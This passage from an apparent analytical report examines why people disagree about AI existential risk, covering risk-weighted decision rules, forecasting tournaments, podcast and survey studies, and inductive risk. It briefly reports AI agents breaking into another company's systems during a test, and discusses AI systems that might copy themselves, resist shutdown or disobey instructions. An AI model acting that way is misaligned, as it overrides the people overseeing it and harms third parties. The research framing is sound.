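A threshold also makes choices depend on how we describe the outcomes. A one-half chance of ten years of happy life is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each too unlikely to count. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by using the extreme ends of the range of outcomes only to break ties. Even then, a chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life just above it.

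Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude an unlikely possibility become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule for excluding unlikely possibilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences.

The rule can also exclude ordinary precautions. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to reject the main longtermist projects for their small chances of success without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal crash on each trip. If she ignored all chances below 1 in 100,000, she would ignore this one on every trip, although over 50,000 trips it adds up to about 1 in 200. Kokotajlo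 still thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction first if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. Whether a donor would ignore a grant's effect depends largely on which probability she compares with the threshold. The chance that Ana's grant makes the difference is 1 in a million, but the chance of the catastrophe may be 1 in 10. If she applies the threshold to the possible states of the world, neither survival nor catastrophe is unlikely enough to ignore, so she can count B's effect of raising the probability of survival from 0.9 to 0.900001. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about donors who prefer global health to reducing the risk of extinction.

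### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Ana might instead keep every probability and give more weight to the worse outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility for people who choose this way. The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which the chooser is sure to do at least as well as, and then adds the possible improvements. If the worse outcome has utility L and the better one has utility H and probability p, the gamble scores

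L + r(p) × (H − L),

where the risk function r rises from 0 when p is 0 to 1 when p is 1. If r(p) = p, the score is the ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only a quarter.

*Choosing a future for humanity*, a Cardiff University blog post, compares two sites for a bird reserve. The first is certain to attract 10 new species. The second has a 60 per cent chance of attracting 20 and otherwise attracts none, so its expected number is higher, at 12. A cautious planner who weights probabilities by r(p) = p² still chooses the first site, because the second scores only 0.36 × 20 = 7.2.

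Suppose Ana uses r(p) = p² and measures utility in lives. She may be cautious about how the world goes. Let survival have a probability of 0.9, and let A save its 1,000 people whether or not the catastrophe follows. A then adds 1,000 to both outcomes, so it scores 1,000. B raises the probability of survival to 0.9 + d, which is worth

[(0.9 + d)² − 0.9²] × 8,000,000,000,

or almost exactly 1.8 × d × 8,000,000,000. Her caution multiplies B's value by 1.8.

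She may instead be cautious about the difference her grant makes. B then has a probability d of making a difference of 8 billion lives and otherwise makes none, so it scores

d² × 8,000,000,000.

| What the donor is cautious about | B's score when d is 1 in a million | Break-even reduction | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (expected value) | 8,000 | 1 in 8 million | B |
| How the world goes | 14,400 | About 7 in 100 million | B |
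| The difference the grant makes | 0.008 | About 1 in 2,800 | A |

Two donors can therefore use the same risk function, describe themselves as cautious and make opposite choices. One is guarding against the catastrophe and sees B as a form of insurance, while the other is guarding against a wasted grant.

Different inputs can weaken or reverse these results. The factor of 1.8 is twice the probability of survival, so if a pessimist puts that probability at 0.3, the factor falls to 0.6 and B scores only 4,800. B is still better than A, but caution about the world now makes B less attractive than expected value does.

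Caution about the difference one makes does not always favour A either. If B protected 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, it would score 10,000 even with the probability squared. Beckstead and Thomas point out that risk-weighted expected utility is still reckless unless utility has an upper limit, because a large enough prize can make up for any reduction in weight.

### The desire to make a difference

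Greaves and colleagues suspect that many donors who avoid work on preventing extinction because it is risky are thinking about the difference they themselves make. They argue that this attitude is not purely benevolent, because a purely benevolent person always prefers the option that is better for the world.

In one of their examples, a coin toss determines how good the world will be. The table below uses this example, with one of the amounts filled in.

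| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| First grant | 20 | 10 |
| Second grant | 10 | 30 |

The first grant leaves the world at 10 or 20 with equal probability, and the second leaves it at 10 or 30. The second is clearly better for the world. But the first improves the world by 10 whichever outcome occurs, while the second improves it by either 0 or 30. If a donor is risk-averse about the difference she makes, with r(p) = p², she scores the first grant at 10 and the second at 7.5, so she chooses the first.

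Such donors can also do less good together than they could have. Suppose Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. Each man scores his safe project at 1.5 and his risky one at 1, so both choose the safe one and together do 3 lives' worth of good, when they would have been certain to save four lives if both had chosen the risky one.

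They could avoid this by considering the difference they make together, but then they have to decide how large the group is. Suppose 100,000 donors like Ana could jointly remove the whole 10 per cent risk. Judged together, B would score 80 million against A's 100 million. B's score would be 800 per donor, compared with 0.008 when each considers only her own grant. Greaves and colleagues suspect that there is no good reason to stop at any particular group, and that including everyone leads back to caring about how well the world goes.

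A donor might answer that she wants her life to have meant something, and that if her grant achieves nothing, she will have made a sacrifice for nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this understandable but doubt that it is coherent for people who set out to help others. They also accept that compassion or justice may count in favour of global health. Ana could appeal to either, but then she and Ben would no longer agree about morality.

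### Whether a decision rule is a value

Their disagreement might be about values. In expected utility theory, somebody is risk-averse about lives saved when each additional life adds less utility than the one before. Ana would choose A if, for her, saving 8 billion people had less than a million times the utility of saving 1,000, whereas for Ben it has 8 million times the utility. If utility measures how good an outcome is, they don't share the same moral weights. But Beckstead and Thomas note that utility can also reflect an aversion to risk in value itself. Ana may agree that saving 8 billion people is 8 million times as good as saving 1,000 and still choose A.

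Ben might call her irrational. He has a strong case if her preferences are circular, or if she claims to care only about the world and then chooses a grant that is worse for it. But he cannot call her irrational just for departing from expected value, because his own rule is reckless and so conflicts with principles that also look like requirements of reason.

Buchak's theory suggests that they disagree about something other than credences or utilities, because it keeps the risk function separate from both. Two people might then differ in their attitude to risk much as they differ in taste. The comparison with taste works better when people gamble with their own money than when they risk other people's lives. Buchak makes the moral claim that someone choosing for others should avoid risk by default, a view that *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* examines.

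Ana and Ben can therefore find where they differ by swapping decision rules, but to learn what kind of difference it is, Ben has to ask Ana why she uses hers. If she wants her own money to have achieved something, that is a value about her own role. If she thinks it is wrong to gamble with the lives of the 1,000, that is a moral claim about what she owes them. If she has no further reason, only her attitude to risk explains her rule, and a difference in attitudes to risk is the best candidate for a third kind of disagreement.

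### Risk aversion and a longer future

Caution about the world favoured B when only the 8 billion people now alive were at stake, but it may favour something else once later generations count. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that efforts to secure a long and happy future also raise the chance of a long and miserable one.

The Cardiff post simplifies the possibilities to painless extinction, a trillion happy future lives and a trillion miserable ones. If these are worth 0, 1 and −1, and h is the probability that the future is happy if humanity survives, then survival has an expected value of 2h − 1, which is positive when h is above 0.5. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted score is 2h² − 1, which is positive only when h is above about 0.71. At h = 0.7, survival has an expected value of 0.4 but a risk-weighted score of −0.02, so a cautious chooser would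 prefer certain extinction.

Donors do not choose between certain extinction and certain survival, however. If s is the probability of survival, the score for the whole prospect is

−1 + [1 − (1 − h)s]² + (hs)².

When s is 0.9, a small increase in s raises the score if h is above about 0.55. So someone who would prefer extinction in the all-or-nothing choice at h = 0.7 should still support a grant that makes survival slightly more likely.

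In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew concludes that risk-sensitive rules sometimes recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to take this as a reason to reject the argument's moral premises, but he does not say whether they should. Readers could also reject the risk-sensitive rules.

A reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argues that even a very risk-averse person might do better to reduce the dangers humanity will face later than to end its history. It adds that deferring to future people's risk attitudes is hard because present actions affect both those attitudes and who those people will be. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* finds that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk and works when the choice affects who will exist.

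### Precaution and the worst case

Under precautionary rules, which are common in environmental policy, governments should act against serious or irreversible harm without waiting for proof. People who put catastrophe first can appeal to these rules because extinction is irreversible and proof would come too late. So can people who put present harms first, because a cautious regulator might keep hiring software off the market until its makers had shown that it was fair, and might refuse to give up 1,000 certain rescues for a project that could fail or backfire. To use such a rule to choose between A and B, somebody has to specify how likely a harm must be to count and how much certain loss is acceptable to prevent it, and Ana and Ben would disagree about both.

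Maximin is more exact, but it favoured A in the running example only because B left some chance of catastrophe. If B eliminated a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe, maximin would favour B, even though this would prevent only eight expected deaths.

Under a less extreme rule, the donor considers the worst case among probabilities instead of outcomes. When the evidence supports only a range of credences, the donor compares each option's lowest expected value in that range. Greaves and colleagues treat this as the strongest form of ambiguity aversion (a dislike of gambles with unknown odds) in one standard model.

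This rule can also support either option. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 1 and 20 per cent, and B would remove one part in 100,000 of that chance. B prevents 800 expected deaths if the chance is 1 per cent and 16,000 if it is 20 per cent, compared with 1,000 for A. A donor who worries about how little her grant might achieve assumes 1 per cent and chooses A, while one who worries about how badly the world might go assumes 20 per cent and chooses B.

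The first donor's choice also depends on counting only A's direct effects. If she also counts the indirect effects, cluelessness about them may mean that neither option has a secure worst case.

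## What studies of the dispute over AI risk have found

Researchers have used forecasts, interviews and surveys to find out what divides people over AI risk. Most of the research suggests that people who disagree expect different things to happen, but it offers much less evidence on how they would split a budget.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

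Eleven of the participants were sceptics, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1 per cent in a forecasting tournament that FRI ran in 2022. Nine of them were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, and two were experts in a relevant field. The other eleven participants, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI started looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

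The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks they held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. FRI defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or world output is below $1 trillion a year.

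| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
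| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups barely converged. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the political response to AI that spring rather than to anything a sceptic had told them. At the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2 per cent, and the least worried member of the other group put it at 2.4 per cent. FRI thinks that broader differences in worldview contributed to the lack of convergence. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain it, because the participants could summarise each other's arguments well.

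This outcome is not unusual when opponents work together. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in similar projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent does not measure how far experts in general disagree. Both groups expected very capable systems by 2100, so the gap is not mainly about what AI will be able to do. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant respect, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

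The forecasts for the next thousand years are much closer together. They cover a longer period and a wider set of outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics' estimate rises from 0.12 to 30 per cent between the two questions, but the published medians do not show how much of the rise comes from the extra time and how much from the milder outcomes. The difference in timing could still matter to a donor, because someone who expects the danger to come centuries from now can leave more of the work to later generations.

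### When a large gap in forecasts makes no difference

One of the sceptics wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity will die, because both are far too high.

The running example shows when this is right. Sixty per cent of 8 billion people is 4.8 billion, so the expected death toll is 48 million on the lower forecast and 1.2 billion on the higher one. If option B removes more than 1/48,000 of the risk, it prevents more than 1,000 expected deaths on either forecast and is better than option A. If it removes less than 1/1,200,000, A is better on either forecast. The 25-fold difference between the forecasts changes the choice only when the share B removes lies between those two figures.

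The sceptic's remark is therefore most plausible for governments, which may be able to remove a noticeable share of the risk, and less plausible for a small grant. The remark also shows that members of opposite groups in the FRI study could support the same policy, and that a reader cannot infer someone's priorities from their forecast alone.

### The search for decisive evidence

FRI also asked the participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising, each participant estimated the chance of a positive answer and the chance they would then give to catastrophe.

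One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. Years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. However, FRI calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

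There is a mathematical reason why better questions are hard to find. Rosenberg and colleagues give figures for two imaginary participants, one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and one who puts it at 1 per cent. Suppose that they are considering the same question and agree that the chance of a yes is 20 per cent. A yes would move them to 6.2 and 3.37 per cent, and a no would move them to 29.7 and 0.41 per cent. The gap between them would be 2.8 points after a yes and 29.3 points after a no. The average is

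0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points,

which is what it was before. This is because a consistent person's present credence is already the average of the credences that the possible answers would lead to. When two people agree on how likely each answer is, learning it cannot bring them closer on average, although a particular answer may. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if they also disagree about how it will turn out.

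The groups also differed in which questions would most have changed their minds. For the concerned participants, these were mostly about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while for the sceptics they were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Research that resolved one group's doubts might therefore not change the other group's views.

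Most of these questions run until 2030, so it is too early to score them. The 2022 tournament provides some evidence about the sceptics, because FRI recruited the sceptics from it. There, superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and domain experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports a follow-up which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to the results AI achieved on several benchmarks.

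These errors are a reason to distrust slow forecasts of AI progress, but they may do little to bring the groups closer to agreement. FRI found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux, so a sceptic could accept having been wrong about mathematics and keep almost the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Recent evidence on the capabilities in METR's question is more worrying than reassuring. OpenAI and METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, although this does not show that the agents can copy themselves or resist being shut down.

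### Premises in podcast interviews

The FRI study needed months of cooperation from the people it examined. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in public interviews instead. They used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They treated each opinion about AI as the conclusion of a chain of premises, and sorted the premises into five types:

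- Factual premises describe how things are or have been.
- Forecasts describe what will happen.
- Causal premises describe what leads to what.
- Definitional premises fix what a word covers.
- Evaluative premises judge something to be good or bad.

Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about AI and extracted the chains of reasoning, adding premises that the guest had apparently taken for granted. A third model compared their work and produced the final version. This gave 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.

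The models then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs about existential risk, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. Within those inconsistent pairs, the models looked for divergences, meaning premises that contradicted each other. They classed a divergence as a root if it would remain after the two speakers settled the others.

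One pair is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligent system. The models found seven disagreements between the two men, three of which were root disagreements. The first is a forecasting question about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones. The third is whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to each new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

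The next table gives each type's average share of root divergences. The figures in brackets are the shares expected if each type's share of divergences matched its share of the premises the speakers used.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
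| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% of all divergences (25.6%) |

On existential risk and jobs, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI would do and how. They disagreed about values less often than their use of evaluative premises would predict. On companionship, evaluative premises were behind about a third of all divergences, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. However, the study included only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions about companionship, and the excess has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.8 to 20.6 points, so it may be due to chance.

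The debate over AI companionship offers an example of such a difference. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argues that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the same good as comfort from a person. He doesn't dispute her measurements, and more data about loneliness would not resolve his doubt.

### How far to trust the percentages

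Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts is likely to miss them. Koçak and colleagues reduce this problem by asking the models to fill in missing premises, and the models supplied 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises in their data. But the models can only supply what a speaker's argument seems to need. A guest who argues that extinction is unlikely, for example, does not need to say how many present deaths would be worth accepting to prevent it.

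Two doctoral students checked the chains extracted for thirty guests and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. They judged the finished chains using the models' summaries of the interviews, so their check is weaker evidence about whether the summaries left anything out. They did not check the later steps, in which the models decided which premises clashed and which clashes were roots.

An "evaluative" premise is not always a moral one. The models put in this category a premise from the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. That is a standard for judging evidence, and people who care about the same things could reach different credences because they disagree about it. The 11.1 per cent for existential risk may therefore include some disagreements that are not about moral values, and it may miss moral disagreements that never came up.

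The guests are also mostly scientists, founders and commentators, and they are answering one interviewer's questions on one podcast. A study of campaigners against present harms, who might express their values more openly, could give a different result.

### Two pictures of AI among experts

A survey avoids some of these problems by putting the same statements to everyone. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI or studied it at graduate level. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

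The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool that people control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks were overstated and that AI development should go faster. Those in the other saw AI as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters differ mainly over what AI is and how it will behave, which fits the podcast study.

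Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. The two views are compatible, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to work on it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from staying switched on and acquiring resources. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People who were already worried may also have been more likely to read about the subject. Respondents' views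 hardly changed after they read a short text on AI.

The sample was small and self-selected. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of it, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. None of the nine statements required respondents to choose between a present harm and a catastrophe. The closest was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42 per cent agreed with it. The survey defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Somebody might agree with the statement because they think such systems are a century away, or because they think people should deal with present harms first even if the danger is nearer.

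One respondent made the comparison unprompted, answering a question about misconceptions by saying that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than an evil AI destroying humanity.

### Agreeing that extinction is bad

Koçak and colleagues conclude that expert disagreement about AI risk is mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. Their evidence supports this for disputes about how likely a particular danger is, but does not cover disputes about whether to spend money on reducing that danger or on something else.

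LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable, and so do Ana and Ben, but this doesn't show how many certain deaths any of them would accept to make extinction slightly less likely. The podcast study compares optimists with pessimists about one risk at a time, so it would miss a disagreement between two guests who were equally pessimistic about both jobs and extinction but differed on which to spend a budget on.

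In one case, the study's models compared the economist Paul Krugman, who thought that current automation was not a different kind of threat from earlier automation, with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who thought that talk of controlling a future superintelligence distracted from problems such as lost jobs. The models first classed the two conclusions as incompatible, but then recorded no divergence because Krugman's premises were about whether automation was destroying jobs and Ng's were about which problems deserved attention. This was correct under the method's rules, since the premises did not contradict each other, but the study's percentages therefore do not reflect Ng's view about which problems should come first.

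The FRI study had a similar restriction, because it asked participants to find evidence that would change their estimate of a probability. An argument that people who are suffering now have a stronger claim to help could not count as a crux, however much it mattered to someone, because it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. Koçak and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as independent support, on the grounds that months of discussion would have revealed hidden values.

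The substitution test starts by specifying a choice, which neither study did. FRI's participants estimated the chance of catastrophe without stating how far a given sum of money would reduce it or what else the money could buy. The two studies' results therefore do not show whether people who agreed on every forecast would still choose differently.

### Asking the public to choose

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to compare extinction with present problems. The questions covered extinction from any cause, including AI.

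People's answers about extinction risk depended heavily on how they were asked. In a survey of 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and the median respondent wanted to spend 11 per cent of global income on it. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

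Respondents ranked extinction low even though they did not think it almost impossible. The median American in the first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median among 143 Chinese respondents was 15 per cent. The median American said the chance would have to be 30 per cent for extinction to become the top priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40 per cent.

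Researchers then tried to lower this threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve the highest priority. This made the stakes of extinction more vivid by comparison, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. All participants also rated how they would divide limited resources between extinction and five present issues, on a scale from −3 for the present issue to +3 for extinction. The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

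In a further experiment, some of the 568 participants received training in calculating expected values. The training did not change their priorities (−0.69, compared with −0.68 for the others), but it lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction. The median estimate was 5 per cent among those who had the training and 12 per cent among those who did not.

This last result comes closest, among these studies, to showing what happens when one probability estimate is substituted for another. If people based their priorities on the estimates they reported, a lower estimate should have moved them towards present issues. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. People might also hold moral views that the questions did not capture, such as a stronger duty to those already suffering, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not examine this closely.

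Another possible explanation is factual. Most participants thought that society could reduce the risk, but nobody told them how much a given amount of spending would reduce it. Someone who halves their estimate of the chance of extinction but thinks that spending barely affects it has no reason to change priorities. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to state the effect of the spending, as the running example does, and then vary it.

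### The Distraction Argument

Many critics of prioritizing future catastrophe claim that talk of extinction already takes attention away from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Distraction Argument and reconstruct it from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews, including several from the public exchange of 2023.

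The first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to focus their legislation on possible future systems.

The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to deny one of them.

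Swoboda and colleagues find the first effect poorly supported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of existential risk was growing, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both, because it attracted investors and made people worry about faster progress. Even if the talk did attract money, some of it could fund work on present harms. On the second effect, they point out that executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside academics, politicians and civil society representatives, who did not all share the companies' interests.

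One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so readers may want to check the paper's reasoning. Its point about investment does not depend on trusting its authors. The critics support their causal claim with a sequence of events and a motive, but do not compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

A company with a biased product has a reason to play up distant dangers, but a company that wants to avoid strict rules on its most advanced systems has a reason to play them down. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, argued that current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future AI were speculative.

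The claim that talk of extinction distracts people is about cause and effect, so it can be true whether or not present harms matter more. Ben could accept it and still think the distraction worthwhile, and Ana could reject it and still choose option A.

### Testing the effect on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the claim that such narratives are a distraction. In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to read five news headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or to read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were or how serious they would be.

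The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that measured this. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. If the headlines had distracted people from those harms, these ratings should have fallen.

The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They repeated the measurement in the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate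 harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

These results count against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. The paper's title claims more than that, but participants saw the headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also measured public opinion, while three of the four effects in Swoboda's reconstruction concern executives, companies and legislators.

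Ratings are also limited as a test of distraction because a participant can rate both kinds of risk higher. But a foundation's budget and a parliament's time are finite, so giving more to one risk leaves less for the other. To test the Distraction Argument where it matters most, researchers would have to compare grants, laws or hearings before and after attention to existential risk increased, and estimate what would have happened without that increase.

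## When facts and values cannot be cleanly separated

The substitution test requires each party to state a credence free of moral weights. Ana and Ben can do this because they think in numbers. Most people instead call a danger "real", "unproven" or "speculative", and some philosophers of science argue that nobody can choose between such words on the evidence alone.

### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic case that doing science requires value judgments in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers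 call the possibility of such mistakes inductive risk.

A short calculation shows how much confidence is enough. Let p be the credence that a danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Someone who treats the danger as real has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and someone who dismisses it has an expected cost of pM. Treating it as real is cheaper when

p > F/(F + M).

| Cost of a false alarm (F) | Cost of a miss (M) | Threshold | Description of a danger with a 5% credence |
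|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% | Real |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | Speculative |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Speculative |

Two people who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent can describe the danger in opposite ways only because they disagree about how bad each possible error would be. A listener would probably conclude that they disagree about the facts.

The same thing can happen to Ana and Ben. Suppose a study finds that option B would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in a million, and each of them is 50 per cent confident in it. If the study is wrong, B achieves nothing, and choosing it loses the 1,000 lives that option A would have saved. If the study is right, Ben counts choosing A as a loss of 7,000 lives, the difference between B's 8,000 expected lives and A's 1,000. He needs to be more than 12.5 per cent confident in the study to choose B, so he thinks it is good enough to act on. If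 Ana gives deaths in the catastrophe a weight of 0.2, B is worth 1,600 to her when the study is right, and choosing A loses only 600. She needs to be more than 62.5 per cent confident, so she calls the study too speculative.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave other people to judge how serious an error would be. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and the harm from an error can differ between them. The chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus might be low enough for someone treating animals and too high for someone treating children.

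If Jeffrey is right, the substitution test works as long as people report probabilities. Rudner had anticipated this answer and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a further claim about it. This reply is convincing for a person's private credence, but a published estimate is different because somebody has to choose the data and decide when to stop checking.

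Heather Douglas develops this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her cases is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide malignant makes a false alarm more likely, and calling it benign makes a miss more likely. The pathologist's choice therefore affects the data later used to calculate a probability.

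Tests of AI systems leave room for similar choices. Suppose researchers read 100 records of an AI system at work, and the system clearly disobeys its instructions in 10 and may have done so in another 30. They could report a rate of 10 or 40 per cent. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic, METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Nothing suggests that METR's staff chose among them on moral grounds, but readers who cannot see the evidence cannot check how much the choice mattered.

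The researchers in the example could report that 10 records are clear and 30 are not. Gregor Betz defends this kind of hedging in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can qualify their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. Katie Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) explains why advisers often cannot go that far. They have to fit complicated beliefs into whatever scale policymakers use, and a poor fit can mislead in either direction. The UN's climate panel, for example, uses "exceptionally unlikely" for chances up to 1 per cent and "very unlikely" for chances up to 10 per cent. If the evidence supports anything from 0.5 to 3 per cent, "exceptionally unlikely" may understate the risk and "very unlikely" may overstate it.

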